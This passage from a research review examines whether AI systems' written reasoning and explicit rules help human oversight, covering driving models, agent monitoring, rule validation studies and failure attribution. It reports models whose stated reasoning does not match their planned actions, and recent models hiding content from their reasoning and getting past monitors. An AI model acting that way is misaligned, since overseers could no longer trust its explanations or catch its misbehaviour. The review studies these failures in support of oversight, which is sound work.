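| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to wrong text. Across the two models, deletion and filler averaged 15.65% of the camera effect, while the three changes of meaning averaged 3.26%. Replacing ORION's decision with its opposite moved the car no further than a paraphrase did. An empty slot is probably unfamiliar to a model that always had text there during training, so a reaction to it doesn't show that the model normally uses what the text says. AutoVLA was more sensitive to a rewritten decision than the 3.26% average suggests, with about 8% of the camera effect on one test set and 10% on the other.

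Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse pattern. The three changes of meaning had effects 14.48% to 19.46% as large as the camera effect, but deleting the sentence made almost no difference. The network can apparently plan much the same path without the sentence, yet a wrong sentence still shifts the path partway towards the wrong decision. An engineer could therefore influence this model by editing its reasoning, but could not reliably steer it. In Alpamayo-R1, rewriting the decision had a clear effect (about 15%), but swapping or negating it had almost none.

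Measuring these effects against the effect of blanking the cameras makes some of them look smaller than they are. Blanking the cameras removes the whole scene, whereas many edits call for only a slight change of course. Suppose a car planned to pass half a metre to the right of its lane's centre, and the edited text says to pass half a metre to the left. Even if the car follows the edit fully, no waypoint moves by more than a metre, so the effect can't exceed about 30% of the camera effect for Alpamayo-1.5. An average of 19% could therefore mean that the text has a weak influence on large decisions or a strong influence on small ones. It could also mean that the car followed the text fully in a few scenes and not at all in many others. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to work out how far the car would move if it followed each edit fully.

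### Whether the car goes where the text says

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasoning matched the trajectory. For scenes where the reasoning specified a move left or right, they looked at which side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, roughly the rate expected by chance.

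AutoVLA's text described its path best, even though the path depended little on the text's meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 depended on the meaning most and had one of the worst matches between text and path. A text can match an action without influencing it if both follow from something else. For example, AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with the images, and an instruction to turn left would push both its text and its path towards a left turn. An overseer who checks only whether the explanation fits the behaviour would therefore rate AutoVLA highly without learning how much its path depends on the text.

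The poor match for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to measuring the endpoint. Their sentences often describe a nudge, such as moving right to clear barricades on the left side of the lane. A car that nudges around an obstacle may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the trajectory. If the road also bends left, the endpoint will lie to the left even though the car passed the obstacle on the right. AutoVLA's endpoints for stated left and right moves lay a median of 7.06 metres apart on DriveLM, which suggests it was mostly describing turns. For Alpamayo-1.5 the gap was 0.01 metres. A fairer test of a nudge would measure the car's position within its lane as it passes the obstacle.

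In a further experiment, the researchers changed the scene and let the model write new reasoning. In 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, they used image-editing software to erase the object that the model had named as its reason, along with shadows and reflections. The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, so the text did respond to the images, but the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers found these mismatches by inspection and did not report how often they occurred.

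### Whether reinforcement learning made the difference

All three changes of meaning had a larger effect in Alpamayo-1.5 than in Alpamayo-R1, and the effect was about six times as large for swapped and negated decisions. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two versions differ only in the last stage of training. Developers trained Alpamayo-R1 to imitate examples, and gave Alpamayo-1.5 additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *CausalDriveBench* describes a reward for the Alpamayo family based on the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the trajectory and the consistency between them. A reward for consistency could well have taught Alpamayo-1.5 to follow its own text.

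The direction test fits this explanation less well. If the reward had made text and action consistent, Alpamayo-1.5 should have matched its stated direction more often than Alpamayo-R1, but it matched slightly less often (46% against 49%). The endpoint measure may have been too crude to detect an improvement. A model can also earn a consistency reward without relying more on its text, by writing text that fits the action it was going to take anyway. One pair of models isn't enough to test the explanation. Researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without the consistency component, several times each.

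The consistency reward may also make a model worse at causal reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* contains 7,285 questions about what causes a car to behave as it does, such as whether a parked van matters to the car's current speed. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model that the paper treats as its parent. OpenREAD, a driving model whose reward scores its answers separately from its trajectory, scored only 2.3 points below its own parent. *CausalDriveBench* suggests that a consistency reward penalises reasoning that doesn't fit ordinary driving, even when the reasoning is correct. This hypothesis is based on three models that differ in many other ways.

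### Taking the reasoning out of training

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same model with different information missing and compared how well each one drove. Their training data came from about 50,000 recorded scenes in nuPlan. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each scene after receiving the true positions of the objects and the path the human driver went on to take, so the model learned from explanations of decisions the driver had already made.

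| Version of the model | Closed-loop score over 3 seconds | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route; writes reasoning | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images, motion and route; no reasoning | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Motion and route only; no images, no reasoning | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images only; writes reasoning | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Removing the reasoning barely affected the driving model's planning, but removing the written record of the car's speed, past positions and route made it much worse. Song and colleagues conclude that the model plans by extending its recent motion, and that its reasoning is a by-product.

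The third row shows that a model given no images drives as well on this test as one given all of them, probably because a car's path over the next three seconds usually continues its path over the last few. If the images don't matter in a test, we shouldn't expect reasoning about them to matter either. We can therefore learn little from this result about scenes where recent motion is a bad guide, such as when a child steps into the road.

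Training experiments test whether learning to write reasoning makes a model drive better, while edits test whether its driving depends on that reasoning. A model that depends entirely on its reasoning could still score no higher than one that has learned to drive without it.

Song and colleagues did edit the reasoning of a finished model, although Manalu and colleagues criticise them for never doing so. They replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the closed-loop score went from 92.4 to 92.2. This supports the same conclusion as the edits to AutoVLA and ORION. However, two quite different paths can score equally well, so a steady score is weaker evidence than an unchanged trajectory that the stated reasoning doesn't affect the driving.

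Their most direct evidence comes from falsifying the record of the car's motion. When they gave the model a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's real speed, the end of its planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would carry a car. They also mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the planned manoeuvre reversed while the written reasoning still gave correct arguments for the original direction. A supervisor reading the text would therefore have approved a turn in the opposite direction to the one the car planned.

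### Contradictory reasons for one scene

*CausalDriveBench* reports a third kind of experiment, on a single scene in which a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light. Researchers replaced each model's reasoning with five incompatible versions: a warning about a pedestrian near the crossing, a report of a red light with an order for emergency braking, and separate instructions to accelerate faster, turn left and turn right. If the text controlled the car, the five trajectories would diverge. The researchers then repeated the test while hiding the images, the record of the car's motion, or both.

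With all the inputs available, changing the text didn't make the paths spread apart in any of the four models tested. OpenREAD began to respond to the text without the images, and responded clearly without the record of the car's motion as well. So its text can steer the car, but the other inputs normally outweigh it. Alpamayo-1.5 didn't respond to the text under any condition. Removing its reasoning altogether, while keeping the images and motion record, left the path almost unchanged.

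That last result agrees with what Manalu and colleagues found when they deleted Alpamayo-1.5's sentence. But the lack of response to contradictory text conflicts with their finding that wrong sentences moved its path by about half a metre or more on average. Both findings could be right if the model follows its text in some scenes and not in others, since an average over 349 events can include many with no effect. *CausalDriveBench* also judged the plotted paths by eye, which makes a half-metre shift easy to miss, although an order to brake immediately should have produced a much larger one. Running the same five texts on all 349 events and measuring the shifts in metres would show which explanation is correct.

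The benchmark's other results support the idea that writing about driving and driving are separate skills in these models. Across 13 models, the accuracy of their answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their trajectories (about −0.1). Researchers also told the models to suppose that something in the scene was different and to plan accordingly. ORION produced essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7%.

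All three studies found that the images or the car's recent motion influenced the path more than the written reasoning did. Their results differ on how much influence the text still has, which seems to vary with the model. Of these methods, only editing a finished model's written reasoning can prove that the model relies on it, and only for the model, scenes and kinds of edit tested. Hiding the other inputs shows whether a model can use its text, but not whether it does so on the road. An engineer who corrects a driving model's written reasoning therefore can't assume that the car will follow the correction.

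### Asking a language model to state its assessment

Two tool calls can't be compared by distance in metres. Chen, Qian and colleagues avoided this problem in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (August 2026) by choosing a decision with only four possible answers. An assistant has retrieved notes about a user and must decide whether to use them, ignore them, replace an old note with a newer one, or ask the user. In one example, the assistant must choose a seat for Jordan's flight. An earlier and a later note both record an aisle seat, so the assistant should use them.

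Many developers would add an output field in which the model must first classify the notes in one of four ways: active, irrelevant or out of date, superseded by newer information, or too incomplete to decide. Each classification corresponds to one decision. This structured intermediate output gives an overseer something to check.

Chen and colleagues wrote 40 sets of four examples. Within a set, the task wording is the same and only the notes differ, so each of the four decisions is correct for one example. They tested two models three times on all 160 examples, using five prompts that were as alike as possible.

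| What the prompt shows and requests | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 44.0% | 54.8% |
| Shows definitions of the states; requests the decision only | 53.1% | 59.8% |
| Shows definitions; requests state and decision | 44.6% | 58.1% |
| Shows definitions; requests state, rationale and decision | 47.9% | 57.9% |
| Shows definitions; requests the state, and code picks the decision | 45.0% | 56.9% |

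Compared with asking for the decision alone, asking for the state as well raised accuracy by 0.6 points for Llama and 3.3 for GPT-OSS, and neither gain was statistically significant. Showing the definitions without asking for the state raised accuracy more, by 9.2 and 5.0 points. The prompts in the second and third rows differ only in whether the model must write down the state, and both models were less accurate when they had to. For Llama, this requirement cancelled nearly all the benefit of the definitions. Chen and colleagues warn that the benefit of the definitions may itself be superficial, because they closely paraphrase the four decisions and so hint at the answers.

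The last row is a binding structure because code turns the state into the decision. As with the shop's "eligible" field, the decision's complete reliance on the state didn't make the state correct. The model picked the wrong state, and so the wrong decision, about half the time.

To test how much the models rely on the state when no code forces them to, the researchers put the state in the prompt themselves. With the correct state, Llama chose the right decision in 52.7% of cases and GPT-OSS in 65.0%. With a wrong state, the figures fell to 37.5% and 50.0%. The supplied state therefore affected both models' decisions, but neither model followed it consistently, even though a correct state almost reveals the right decision. The prompt never specified which decision went with which state, which may explain part of the inconsistency. The models also might treat a state they had written themselves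 differently from one supplied to them.

When Llama had to state its assessment, the share of cases in which it correctly asked the user for clarification fell from 15.0% to 0.8%. For GPT-OSS, the share rose from 10.8% to 15.8%. A developer who added the assessment field to make an assistant more transparent could therefore make it stop asking questions without seeing the change in average accuracy. Neither model handled the distinctions well. Llama never got all four examples in a set right, with or without the field, and GPT-OSS did so in 1.7% of attempts without it and 5.0% with it.

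An earlier version of the experiment suggested that structured prompts brought large gains. Chen and colleagues then found that a simple statistical classifier that only counted words chose the right decision in 89.6% of its 480 examples. None of those examples required ignoring the notes. The earlier prompts had also changed the definitions, wording and output format together, so no one could attribute the gains to the state field. The newer examples are artificial too, and the experiment ends when the assistant chooses a decision, so it doesn't show what the assistant would then have done with a tool.

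### Written reasoning as a clue for monitors

A monitor that watches an agent for misbehaviour can make do with less than full reliance. It needs reasoning that tends to look different when the agent misbehaves. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs. It writes something revealing in 60% of those runs, and something that looks equally suspicious in 1% of its honest runs. The chance that a flagged run is a bad one is then

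0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 38%.

If the monitor flags a run, the chance that the run is bad rises from 1% to 38%, so it is well worth investigating. But a run that the monitor doesn't flag still has a 0.4% chance of being bad. An overseer can use such reasoning to raise an alarm, but should be much more reluctant to use it to approve an action.

The case for monitoring is stronger when a task is too hard for the agent to do without writing. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word, so for a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. A sentence may still misstate the reason for an action, but some of the information the agent needs has to be in the text, where a monitor may find it. This argument doesn't support monitoring the driving models, because they can plan a few seconds of driving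 without writing anything. It applies better to an agent that has to work out a plan with many steps.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors that read an agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The study scored each monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it caught by the share of good runs it cleared. A monitor that flags everything, like the smaller judge in Mohammadi's support desk, clears no good runs, so it scores close to zero. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) support this kind of monitoring as one safeguard among several. They also warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers could weaken it by changing how they build models.

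By late 2026 there was evidence of such weakening. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. Drawing on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are declining, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is models' need to write out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems each model could solve without written working. The limit rose from problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, for earlier models, to about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

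Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers instructed them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, quotes Astra's documentation, in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

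Models may keep getting better at reasoning without writing as they become more capable. If they do, developers will find it hard to make models more capable while keeping them dependent on written reasoning. A monitor would be able to rely on the text for fewer kinds of tasks with each generation.

Overseers can't just rely on watching actions instead. In AISI's tests, recent models also got past action-only monitors more often than earlier models did. The institute still considers monitoring useful but has seen no sign that the decline in its effectiveness will reverse by itself.

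## Experiments on whether people can find errors in explicit policies

If code enforces an agent's written rules, those rules accurately describe what the agent may do. An overseer who reads them may still fail to notice that a rule is wrong.

Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a system obeys its specification, from validation, checking that the specification gives people what they want. A program can often do the verification, such as confirming that no refund breaks a 14-day limit. But a person has to notice that the limit counts days from dispatch, so some customers run out of time before their parcels arrive.

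### Judging a rule by everything it permits

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people validate rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities may change over time. They quote the following rule from an earlier paper as a simple case:

φ = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

- φ₁ = G[470, 491] (z < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473, 490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
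- φ₃ = F[473, 491] (y < 10.54)

G means that a condition holds throughout the interval in brackets, and F means that it holds at least once in that interval. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The rule can be satisfied in two ways. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the second, z is 1.69 or more at least once from 470 to 491 and y is below 10.54 at least once from 473 to 491.

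The translation is complete, but a reader still can't tell from it whether the agent will behave well. If z stays low, the rule sets no limit on y. If z doesn't stay low, y only has to be below 10.54 for a moment. To judge the rule, the reader has to work out everything the agent could do without breaking it.

In the experiment, a blue agent on a grid had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a rule, and had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. After a tutorial with practice questions, 62 people judged 30 cases each and earned extra money for correct answers.

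On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so approving every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). For example, a rule might require the blue agent to reach the flag within 20 steps and keep away from red agents. A reader may picture the agent carrying the flag home, and approve. But an agent that reaches the flag and stops there also obeys the rule, and it loses. A single losing plan makes a rule invalid, so a reader has to rule out all of them before approving it. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped searching once they had found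 a plan that won.

This bias makes a reviewer's approval much less useful. Suppose 10% of an agent's rules are flawed, and a reviewer approves 80% of the sound rules and 70% of the flawed ones. Among the approved rules, 0.07 / (0.72 + 0.07) ≈ 8.9% are still flawed, so a manager learns very little from an approval.

Each rule appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the poor results. Participants also didn't make significantly more errors on longer rules, but none of the rules was very long (17 to 49 symbols).

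Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored a little higher (a correlation of 0.28). However, the 13 who were familiar with them were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong, so a manager couldn't have used their confidence to decide which judgements to check again.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment on students and researchers who knew a related logic. Those participants did better, but on an easier task, which was to judge whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They were still more reliable at recognising sequences that satisfied the formula than sequences that did not.

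Hosea Siu told MIT News that formal rules might be interpretable in some restricted sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than its own authors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Siu works, similarly says that very few systems in explainable AI research are tested with people.

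### Making readers work through examples

Researchers at the same laboratory then tested whether people would judge rules better if they had to work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game. Two groups could approve a rule only after drawing three plans that obeyed it and won, and reject it only after drawing one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, a program also checked whether each plan obeyed the rule.

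| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't evidence of improvement over the earlier 45%, because participants chose between two answers instead of three.

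The plans that participants drew show part of why the task was hard. In the group without the checking program, 34% of the plans broke the rule they were supposed to obey. When a rule was flawed, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than those who correctly rejected it. So some participants understood the rule but didn't find the plan that would lose, while others gave the right answer for a wrong reason. Three winning plans are weak evidence that a rule is sound when it may permit thousands of others. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

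Accuracy in this experiment did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. The tendency to approve may therefore depend on how researchers set up the task, and reviewers may not all have it to the same degree.

### How a visible formula can hide a mistake

The largest experiments on this question used a simpler explicit rule, a formula for predicting the price of a flat. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total (1,250 in the first, 750 in the second and 1,000 in the third). Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some saw its formula and others only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same flats, all eight facts about each one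 and, with one exception, the same predictions.

In the first experiment, participants had to guess what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. People who could see the model's formula, which used two facts about each flat, guessed best. But when they made their own estimates for ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people whose model used eight facts and had a hidden formula. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

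The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. The second experiment, which cut all prices to a tenth, gave the same result. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how closely people followed the prediction.

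Predicting what a model will do is a different task from noticing its mistake. A participant can predict the price by multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and adding the other terms, but has to think of something the formula leaves out to notice the mistake. Someone who has just calculated the model's answer may even feel that they have checked it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave participants too much to take in, so participants overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The later experiments support this explanation. In the third, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual flats almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A clerk who reviews an agent's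 refunds might likewise do better if they decided each case before reading the agent's rule and if software flagged unusual orders.

### Correcting rules against a source text

People can find and repair errors in explicit rules under better conditions. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) describes an agent that decides whether an insurance contract covers a claim. A language model first translates the contract's 20 to 50 pages of terms into logical rules. For each new claim, another model extracts the facts, such as who is ill and how that person is related to the customer. A theorem prover then works out whether the facts and rules imply that the contract covers the claim. The rules are a binding structure because the prover makes the decision.

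The agent decided 72.94% of a set of travel insurance claims correctly using the rules the language model had written, and 87.17% after people corrected those rules. Restoring missing clauses added 4.71 percentage points, adding missing logical terms added 4.82, and clarifying ambiguous ones added 4.70. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models that read the contract and decided claims directly, scored 76.50%. Peer and Stabinger also varied the language model that extracts the facts, and across four models the corrections raised average accuracy from 71.09% to 83.92%.

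Peer and Stabinger made the corrections themselves by comparing each rule in the contract with its logical translation, without using any claims from the test data. But they had designed the system and knew its logic, and they did not test whether a claims handler or an insurance lawyer could have found the same errors. They call the exercise a proof of concept. They also didn't measure how many errors they had missed, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show what proportion of the errors they found.

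Their task was easier in one important way than judging rules for the flag game, because they could compare each rule with the contract and look for a missing phrase. Siu's participants had to imagine every plan that a rule allowed. Comparing texts side by side is therefore a promising way to check a translation, but it can't reveal a mistake in the contract itself. It may also miss an unwanted result of combining two correctly translated clauses.

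The experiment does show a practical advantage of explicit rules. Once Peer and Stabinger found a missing clause, they could add it to the rules, and the prover applied it to every later claim. By contrast, when researchers edited the driving models' reasoning, correcting a sentence often had little effect on what the car did.

### Judging behaviour instead of rules

Examples of what a rule permits can help even people who read formal logic easily. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous driving situations into signal temporal logic. To compare draft formulas with what they had intended, the researchers used a program that shows what a formula means and produces examples. They report that the program helped them revise their formulas despite their background in logic, but they did not measure the effect.

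Another approach doesn't require people to read the rule. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot to set a table, 15 in person and 12 remotely. No robot set the table wrongly in later tests. The median similarity between what the robot had learned and the correct rule was 0.83, so a robot could pass these tests without having learned the rule exactly.

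*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops this idea for people who know what they want but can't write it in logic. A program starts with a set of candidate rules, which can number in the millions, and shows the user examples of behaviour. The user labels each example as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every rule inconsistent with it. If each label halved the remaining candidates, about 20 labels would reduce a million rules to one.

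The method depends on correct labels, since one wrong label can eliminate the right rule. People also make mistakes about single scenes, as Waymo's remote worker did when asked whether a school bus had its signals on. If every candidate rule lacks a condition that the user needs, more labels won't produce a rule that includes it.

Watching behaviour doesn't reliably teach people to predict it, either. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) showed 39 people how two simulated robots chose their routes. One robot delivered packages and had to weigh crossing mud against taking a longer route. During training, a control group predicted the robot's route in new scenes, another group also explained their predictions, and a third group saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. Teachers have successfully used such erroneous examples in mathematics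 lessons.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted routes, immediately or about a day later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, which Narayan takes as a sign of better retention. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and only 30 people returned for the second test, including just 8 of the 13 who had explained their own predictions. Because the experiment tested whether people could learn a policy from demonstrations, it can't show whether erroneous examples would help someone find a fault in a written rule.

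### Surveys of whether an explanation makes sense

Researchers often just ask people whether they understand an explanation. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, asked this about explanations from a program that schedules nurses' shifts. When a user asks why a nurse didn't get a certain shift, the program tries to build a schedule in which the nurse does get it, then reports which rules that schedule would break.

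Twelve people read two of these explanations and answered the question "Does this explanation make sense?" For each explanation, nine said yes. For the one about a nurse called Howard, the other three said yes after rereading it.

According to Howard's explanation, if he had worked the day shift on 8 February, "all possible schedules would violate policies". The program had not established this. It stopped searching after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found, so a schedule that broke no rules might still have existed. A note below the explanation mentions that other schedules might break different rules, but not that one might break none. Five of the 12 people wanted more information, but the survey had no question about whether the explanation was true.

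A survey like this can't detect a false sense of legibility, because a clear explanation makes sense whether or not it is correct. To detect the problem, researchers need some explanations that they know to be wrong. They can then compare two rates:

- H, the share of wrong explanations that readers reject
- F, the share of correct explanations that readers reject

If H is much higher than F, readers can tell flawed explanations from sound ones. If readers reject 25% of both, H − F = 0 and their approval is worthless as a check, even though 75% of them say that each explanation makes sense. Merhout and Inclezan planted no errors, so their survey gives no estimate of H. The survey can still help designers find confusing sentences, which was closer to its purpose.

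People's impressions were a poor guide in the other experiments too. Siu's participants preferred English text but judged it no more accurately than the other formats. In the first experiment on the prices of flats, people were slightly more confident in the visible two-fact model than in the hidden eight-fact one, although seeing a formula made them worse at correcting the largest mistake. That difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment. While piloting the robot study, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed.

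### What might change with expert overseers

Most of these participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task in a single session. A professional overseer would know the subject, have more time and face consequences for a bad decision, any of which could improve the results. The people who predicted apartment prices in the first two experiments received the same fee however well they did, so they had little reason to look hard for mistakes.

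Real policies would also be harder to check than those in the flag game, where the red agents never moved, winning was exactly defined, and rules were a few lines long. An overseer of a self-driving car has to judge whether rules for driving among moving vehicles meet a goal such as "drive considerately", which nobody can define as precisely.

Expertise in formal logic may not be the most useful kind for finding errors in rules. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods spend little time checking rules by hand, and suggest that auditors or quality inspectors, who are trained to find ways around rules, might do better. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a working agent's rules and giving the rules to the people who would normally approve them, with their usual tools and deadlines.

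## Tracing failures through the records of LLM agents

An overseer who misses a flaw in an agent's rules or plan may still find it by reading the trace after a failure. Dividing an LLM agent into named parts, such as a planner, a searcher and a verifier, should make it clearer which part failed, much as the modules of Uber's test car helped investigators. But the failure may still be hard to trace, because the parts of an LLM agent exchange ordinary sentences and the same part may respond differently to the same message on another run.

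### Which error was decisive

Failure attribution means working out, from the trace of a failed run, which component was responsible and at which step it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed it as a task for programs. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the failed run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the same run with step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If several corrections would have worked, they choose the earliest:

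t\* = min { t : τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds }.

The responsible component is the one that acted at step t\*. Accuracy by component is the share of failures for which a method correctly identifies that component, and accuracy by step is the share for which it correctly identifies t\*. Accuracy by step is usually much lower because one component may act many times.

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 14 days of delivery. On 17 March, a customer asks to return a tablet that the shop dispatched on 1 March and delivered on 6 March.

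| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the others to count the days since dispatch |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds the dispatch date, 1 March |
| 3 | Calculator | Works out that 16 days have passed |
| 4 | Verifier | Confirms that 16 is more than 14 and approves the result |
| 5 | Writer | Tells the customer that the return is too late |

The answer is wrong because only 11 days have passed since delivery. The searcher and the calculator did what the planner asked. The run would have succeeded if the planner's error in step 1 had been corrected, or if the verifier had compared the plan with the written rules in step 4. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the earlier error is the one that counts, so the planner is responsible.

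*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that component misses it. By this definition, the verifier at step 4 is responsible. But if the verifier was told to check only the arithmetic, it did its job, and the blame returns to the planner. The five steps are the same in both cases, so deciding which component is responsible requires reading the verifier's instructions.

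A developer would probably want to repair both components, but a single label identifies only one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because several causes can interact. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that don't decide the outcome, in both successful and failed runs. Looking for a single cause of failure misses these errors, even though the same error might cause a failure in a later run.

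### Tests on logs of what agents wrote

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 agent systems. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files or calculations. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labels depend on their judgement of what a correction would have achieved.

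The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o. When the model read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of failures. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, it found the right step in 14.2%. Neither method achieved both results. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have found the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12%, so the model was useful for finding the agent but hardly better than chance at finding the step. In the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), its accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero.

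The answers were more useful when counted across many failures. On the Magentic-One logs, all three methods tested correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer can use such a tally to choose which component to improve, but a customer can't learn from it why the shop refused a particular refund.

### What complete records add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not all the input it had when writing. If the searcher in the tablet example had received a garbled version of the plan, such a log might not show it. Chen and colleagues judged that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from these logs.

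The TraceElephant benchmark draws on 380 runs by three systems, and 220 of those runs failed. A program between each system and its language model saved every request and response, so each trace contains the full input and output of every step, along with any tool results. Its metadata include each component's instructions and the system's code.

Even with these records, the experts who labelled the failures disagreed at first. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

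α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Agreement between the experts (alpha) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, but an expert might have defended some of the answers that a program gave and that were scored as wrong.

The best method that only read the traces was an agent, also based on GPT-4o, that could look through all the outputs and open any step in full. It named the right component in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record.

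| What the agent could read | Accuracy by component | Accuracy by step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No metadata or inputs | 54% | 17% |

The failures and the judging agent stayed the same, which is good evidence that the missing records caused the decline. Chen and colleagues report that complete traces improved step-level accuracy by 76% in relative terms, a gain of 13 percentage points. Even with complete traces, the agent picked the wrong step in about 70% of failures.

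For these scores, the judge was also given the correct answer to the task, or at least told whether the software passed its tests. Without that information, accuracy fell to 59.1% by component and 26.1% by step. An overseer investigating a complaint may well lack it too.

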